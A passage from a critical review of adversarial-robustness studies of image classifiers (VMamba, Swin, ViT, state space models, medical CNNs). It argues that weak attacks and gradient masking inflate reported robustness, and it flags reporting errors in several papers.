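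| Budget ε | 1/255 (none for Patch-Fool) | 8/255, with some results from 1/255 | 0.3 on MNIST, 0.031 on CIFAR-10 |

### VMamba's lead over Swin

Du and colleagues concluded that VMamba is more robust than transformers. Their PGD attack took five steps, fewer than the eight Bhojanapalli and colleagues used in 2021, and one of their own experiments shows that it was too weak.

To find out why VMamba resisted the attack, they blocked the gradient through one parameter at a time and ran PGD again. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. The last column shows VMamba's lead over Swin, using the more damaging of the two attack versions.

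| Size | Swin | VMamba, full gradient | VMamba, gradient through Δ blocked | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 7.3 | 28.3 | 31.9 | 21.0 |
| Small | 18.3 | 34.5 | 27.8 | 9.5 |
| Base | 21.6 | 33.8 | 23.2 | 1.6 |

Ignoring part of the gradient lowered VMamba-B's accuracy under attack from 33.8% to 23.2%. Both versions of the attack are allowed the same changes to the input, so the model's true robust accuracy is at most 23.2%, and the first result overstated it by at least 10.6 points. Du and colleagues interpret this as a defensive capability of Δ, but it is better described as a masked gradient, because an attacker can leave Δ out of the gradient calculation.

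The remaining 1.6-point lead is not the true gap either, since nobody looked for a similar way to improve the attack on Swin. The result for the tiny models is better supported, because blocking Δ didn't help the attack there, but it was still measured with only five steps of PGD.

Blocking the gradient through A changed nothing in any of the models. A is a fixed weight that does not depend on the image, so its gradient does not affect the gradient with respect to the pixels, and blocking it could not have affected the attack. This explanation is simpler than the one Du and colleagues suggest, which is that the attack has difficulty estimating the gradient through A and that this might stabilize the model.

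Another problem with the study is that its ViT-B/16 classifies only 76.8% of unaltered images correctly, whereas Malik and colleagues measured 84.4% for theirs. Different pre-training could explain the gap. Even so, the study's ViT classified 23.1% of images correctly under PGD, slightly more than Swin-B, which Du and colleagues had singled out as the most robust transformer. If it had started from 84.4% and kept the same proportion of its correct answers under attack, it would have scored 2.3 points higher.

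The results under Patch-Fool favour VMamba more convincingly. With one patch under attack, VMamba-B kept 59.7% accuracy, Swin-B 43.7% and DeiT-B 25.4%. The DeiT scores are close to those of Fu and colleagues for randomly chosen patches (6.6% against 7.4% for DeiT-S), which suggests that the attack worked as intended. If so, it is reasonable to compare the other scores with Fu and colleagues' scores for ResNets. Swin-T kept 40.3% and VMamba-T 50.7%, both well above ResNet-152 at 32.1%. The reversal that Patch-Fool produced for DeiT therefore may not extend to Swin. However, the old ResNets were probably trained without CutMix, which helps against patch attacks.

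Random patch placement probably makes VMamba look more robust than it is. In a separate test on 500 images, VMamba-T was most vulnerable near the centre of the image, where a real attacker would put the patch. VMamba also has no attention weights, so the part of Patch-Fool that targets attention cannot work on it.

### A ranking made of failed attacks

Malik and colleagues included ConvNeXt, which removes the most obvious objection to the choice of CNNs, but their main adversarial result has a different weakness. Under FGSM at 8/255, VMamba-T kept 42.9% accuracy and Swin-T 28.9%, while among the larger models VMamba-B kept 51.2% and Swin-B 54.8%. They conclude that small state space models are more robust than Swin but large ones are not.

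At the same budget, 20 steps of PGD reduced almost every model's accuracy to nearly zero. Under MI-FGSM, the highest accuracy reported for any model attacked directly is 0.20%. Nearly all the images that models still classified correctly under FGSM were therefore vulnerable to changes of the same size that FGSM had missed. VMamba-T's 14-point lead over Swin-T is a difference between two overestimates of robustness, and so is Swin-B's lead.

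The appendix contains a better test, with PGD at smaller budgets. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for some of the models.

| Model | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.68 | 2.04 | 0.08 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 20.18 | 1.60 | 0.02 |
| Swin-T | 12.60 | 1.86 | 0.00 |
| VMamba-T | 24.00 | 5.16 | 0.28 |
| MambaVision-T | 18.38 | 3.04 | 0.16 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 31.02 | 6.24 | 0.18 |
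| ViT-B | 30.94 | 1.30 | 0.08 |
| Swin-B | 30.14 | 9.76 | 0.70 |
| VMamba-B | 33.10 | 9.88 | 0.40 |
| MambaVision-B | 28.80 | 6.40 | 0.72 |

VMamba does best among the base-size models at 1/255, but only by about two points, and its lead over Swin-B is gone at 2/255. Malik and colleagues write that state space models are more robust than ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin in this test. This holds for VMamba at the smallest budget but not for MambaVision-B, which comes last of the five base models. Among the smaller models, the plain ResNet-50 does best at 1/255. Its weights may explain much of that result, since newer training recipes greatly raised ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD in Gavrikov and Keuper's tests.

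VMamba's lead over Swin at 1/255 is also smaller here than in the earlier study, at 11.4 points instead of 21.0 for the tiny models and 3.0 instead of 12.2 for the base models. A longer search is a likely reason, since Malik and colleagues used 20 steps for their other PGD attacks. But the two groups also used different images and perhaps different versions of VMamba. The images in the second study were unusually easy. VMamba-B kept 97.3% accuracy under one of the milder attacks, although it classifies only 83.8% of the full test set correctly without an attack.

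That milder attack comes from an experiment that restricted PGD to low or high frequencies. At a budget of 16/255, low-frequency attacks left VMamba-B with 92.2% accuracy, ConvNeXt-B with 91.7% and Swin-B with 93.3%, but ViT-B with only 77.3%. High-frequency attacks left the first three with between 4.3% and 4.8% and ViT-B with 16.3%. So VMamba behaves much like Swin and ConvNeXt, which also shrink their feature maps from stage to stage, although the three mix information across the image in different ways. The low-frequency accuracies are probably too high, because raising the budget from 12/255 to 16/255 raised MambaVision-B's accuracy from 93.04% to 93.22%, which would never happen with a thorough search.

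Malik and colleagues also fine-tuned models adversarially and attacked them with PGD-100 at 8/255, their most demanding test. The state space model did well on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, but ViT did better on CIFAR-10. This part of the study compared state space models only with ViT and Swin, so it can't show how they would compare with an adversarially trained ConvNeXt.

Their corruption scores contain errors that affect a ranking. The summary table swaps the headings for mean corruption error and average accuracy under shift. It also lists a corruption error of 50.50 for MambaVision-S, the lowest among models of its size, but the model's 19 separate scores average 67.25. With the correct average, it would rank behind VMamba-S (53.08), ConvNeXt-S (59.52) and Swin-S (63.04).

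### State space models that seem robust until AutoAttack

Qi and colleagues provide the clearest example of how much vulnerability a weak attack can miss. They trained five state space architectures on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Each model read an image one pixel at a time and had only two layers for MNIST and four for CIFAR-10. They used several kinds of adversarial training, including the standard PGD-based method and TRADES, Zhang and colleagues' method for balancing clean accuracy against robustness. The table gives percentage accuracy on MNIST.

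| Model | PGD training: clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | TRADES: clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 53.26 | 99.92 | 0.26 | 99.29 | 99.11 | 89.01 |
| DSS | 59.87 | 99.95 | 0.62 | 99.21 | 98.97 | 89.46 |
| S5 | 96.95 | 99.92 | 0.65 | 98.95 | 98.17 | 81.15 |
| Mega | 42.13 | 99.95 | 0.79 | 99.24 | 99.05 | 11.09 |
| Mamba | 37.18 | 99.87 | 0.53 | 98.84 | 98.86 | 53.03 |

After PGD training, S4 classifies 53% of unaltered digits correctly and 99.9% of attacked ones. The usual formula for survival rate, accuracy on attacked digits divided by accuracy on unaltered ones, gives 188%, which no effective attack could produce. AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of all five models to less than 1%.

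Qi and colleagues suggest that the models overfitted to PGD by learning spurious features. One possible reason is that PGD uses the correct label to calculate each perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about the label. A model trained on thousands of such images could learn to predict the label from the perturbation and neglect the digit. Any attack that produces a different pattern would then defeat it.

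The TRADES models score within a point of each other under PGD-10 but range from 11% to 89% under AutoAttack, so a tester using only PGD-10 would have missed the differences. Mega's 11.09% is slightly below the 11.35% that a model would get by answering "1" for every image in the MNIST test set. Models trained with another method, YOPO, scored exactly 11.35% for every architecture, with and without an attack, so they had apparently learned to give that answer every time.

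On CIFAR-10 the errors are smaller, but they still reverse the ranking after PGD training.

| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Survival rate under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega | 72.54 | 40.53 | 25.79 | 35.6% |
| DSS | 64.92 | 37.31 | 31.65 | 48.8% |
| S4 | 64.67 | 36.19 | 30.90 | 47.8% |
| Mamba | 58.69 | 35.98 | 33.07 | 56.3% |
| S5 | 53.93 | 31.49 | 28.89 | 53.6% |

Mega, the only one of the five models that uses attention, drops from first to last, and Mamba rises from fourth to first. The text nevertheless says that Mega did best under both attacks after adversarial training. This is true for TRADES training, where Mega kept 37.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and the next best model kept 32.6%, but not for PGD training.

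The choice of attack also affects Qi and colleagues' conclusion that attention causes robust overfitting, a decline in robustness on test images as training continues. Mega's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 40.5% at its best checkpoint to 30.7% at the end of training, but under AutoAttack it fell only from 25.8% to 25.3%. Most of the decline under PGD-10 came from a shrinking overestimate of robustness, and the model itself had hardly become less robust.

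They then designed a small scaling module to give state space models the benefit of attention without its drawbacks. With TRADES training, the module helped under both PGD-10 and AutoAttack. With PGD training, however, the ReLU version raised DSS's accuracy under PGD-10 by 3.4 points but lowered it under AutoAttack by 3.2 points.

Part of the theory offered for Mamba's weakness is mistaken. Qi and colleagues argue that errors can grow without limit because B̄ contains the inverse of ΔA, which becomes huge as Δ approaches zero. For a state with a single number, the full expression is

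$$\bar{B}=\frac{e^{\Delta A}-1}{\Delta A}\cdot\Delta B$$

The numerator of the fraction shrinks as fast as the denominator, so the fraction approaches 1 and B̄ approaches zero. With A = −1, B = 1 and Δ = 0.01, B̄ is about 0.00995.

The study shows that adversarial training can make small state space models moderately robust on CIFAR-10. It includes no CNN or transformer trained in the same way, and its models read single pixels, so they represent VMamba poorly. The study therefore provides little evidence about how state space models compare with the other families.

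### Thirty-six models and an early transformer

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 CNNs and vision transformers on ImageNet with a budget of 2/255. Their CNNs span several generations but exclude ConvNeXt, and their only transformer design is the original ViT. They leave DeiT, Swin and Mamba to future work. The table compares models of similar size under PGD-20. ResNet-RS is a 2021 revision of ResNet, and EfficientNetV2 is a CNN from the same year.

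| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20, 2/255 (%) | Survival rate | PGD-20, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 60.59 | 31.49 | 52.0% | 13.21 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 21.6 | 68.11 | 39.76 | 58.4% | 17.85 |
| ViT-S/16 | 22.1 | 67.75 | 35.99 | 53.1% | 13.16 |
| ResNet-RS-152 | 86.8 | 67.58 | 39.65 | 58.7% | 19.00 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 68.31 | 36.44 | 53.3% | 13.74 |

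The ranking depends on which CNN is chosen, as it did in the 2021 studies. ViT-S/16 leads ResNet-50 by 4.5 points in robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 2/255, but its higher clean accuracy accounts for 3.7 to 3.8 of those points, and the lead is gone at 4/255. ViT-S/16 trails EfficientNetV2-S by 3.8 points, although their clean accuracy is almost the same.

Testing with AutoAttack could still change these gaps. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, switching from PGD-10 to AutoAttack shifted the comparison by just over two points in the transformer's favour. Awad and colleagues also used a second attack, MIG, but it can't replace AutoAttack because it was usually weaker than PGD-20 when aimed directly at a model. The MIG results also probably contain a copying error, since ViT-S/16 and ViT-S/32 have identical scores at all five budgets although their clean accuracies differ by more than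 nine points.

The introduction describes the adversarial training as identical for all models, but the appendix lists two recipes. The CNNs used SGD and stopped when performance on clean images no longer improved, while the transformers used Adam for a fixed 300 epochs. Separate recipes are sensible, but they mean the gaps in robustness reflect training as well as architecture.

None of this seriously weakens the study's main finding, which concerns attacks prepared on one model and used against another. With a budget of 16/255, images prepared on adversarially trained models reduced other such models to 13.2% accuracy on average, while images prepared on ordinary models left them at 48.1%. The finding is based on successful attacks, which prove that a model can be fooled, whereas a failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak. It applies to MIG and to the four small architectures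 on which the group prepared the images.

### Robust accuracy above clean accuracy in medical images

The impossible pattern from MNIST also appears in a medical benchmark. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan, 2025) tests five CNNs trained to tell benign from malignant skin lesions. Adversarial training used a budget of 2/255, and testing used 4/255 on 660 images. The table gives the adversarially trained models' accuracy in per cent.

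| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | APGD-CE and Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.15 | 82.73 | 66.21 | 27.88 |
| DenseNet-121 | 70.15 | 85.61 | 64.70 | 46.97 |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.15 | 66.36 | 19.85 | 0.15 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 46.52 | 80.76 | 46.06 | 7.42 |
| ConvNeXt | 82.27 | 81.21 | 78.64 | 73.79 |

FGSM made three of the five models more accurate. Either these models had learned to infer the label from the perturbation, or something was wrong with the test. EfficientNet-B2 is less accurate on clean images than labeling every lesion benign, which would be right about 55% of the time.

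Neethunath and colleagues call their final test AutoAttack and describe all four of its parts, but they list settings only for APGD-CE and Square Attack. The DLR loss would not have worked because it needs a third logit and a binary classifier has only two, but they could still have run FAB. Without FAB, the test has no second gradient-based attack that could find adversarial examples when a model's cross-entropy gradient has vanished.

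The benchmark paper concludes that ConvNeXt's design gives it an advantage of more than 25 points. ConvNeXt is clearly the best of the five trained models. But all five used the same optimizer, learning rate and number of epochs, and training evidently failed for several of them. The benchmark therefore compares one successful training run with several unsuccessful ones, and each model was trained only once.

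The explanation for the weak models is also doubtful. Neethunath and colleagues blame the depthwise convolutions in MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2, but ConvNeXt uses them too. On ImageNet, Awad and colleagues' adversarially trained EfficientNet-B2 reached 37.0% accuracy under PGD-20 at 2/255, compared with 31.5% for their ResNet-50. Neethunath and colleagues also credit "transformer-inspired" architectures in their abstract, but their benchmark contains no transformer.

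### Results that fail basic checks

*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2 on four sets of small images. It attacked each model with FGSM, PGD and random noise at budgets from 0.001 to 0.5 and reported only the lowest and highest accuracy.

Several results suggest that the attacks or the evaluation went wrong:

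- MobileNetV2's lowest accuracy on MNIST was 69.6% under PGD but 10.2% under FGSM. PGD should be at least as strong, and if the budget is on the usual scale, accuracy at 0.5 should be no better than guessing, or about 10%.
- On CIFAR-10, random noise lowered DenseNet-121's accuracy to 17.2%, slightly further than PGD at 17.6%.
- ResNet-50 classified 92.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but never more than 51.2% with random noise, even though the smallest budget was a quarter of a grey level. Noise that faint should change almost nothing. A mismatch in preprocessing between the two tests could cause such a drop.
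- DenseNet-121's results for noise and for FGSM are identical to two decimals on both CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house numbers, which looks like a copying error.

John and Behmanush recommend MobileNetV2 for its resistance to attacks on MNIST, but that advice rests largely on the failed PGD attack. The ranking of models may well change with the dataset, as they also argue, but these measurements can't support that broader claim.

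### A parallel in language models

Evaluations of language models have a similar problem. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* cites Ferdaus and colleagues, who found fixed benchmarks insufficient for judging these models in practice, partly because results depend heavily on prompt wording and both human and automated evaluators are biased. A fixed list of prompts covers only some of the inputs a user might send, much as PGD-5 tries only some of the permitted changes to an image, so a model that passes may still fail when someone rephrases the question. Image classification mostly avoids evaluator bias because each image has a known correct label. If two groups use different evaluators for their language models, the gap between the models' scores includes the difference between the evaluators.
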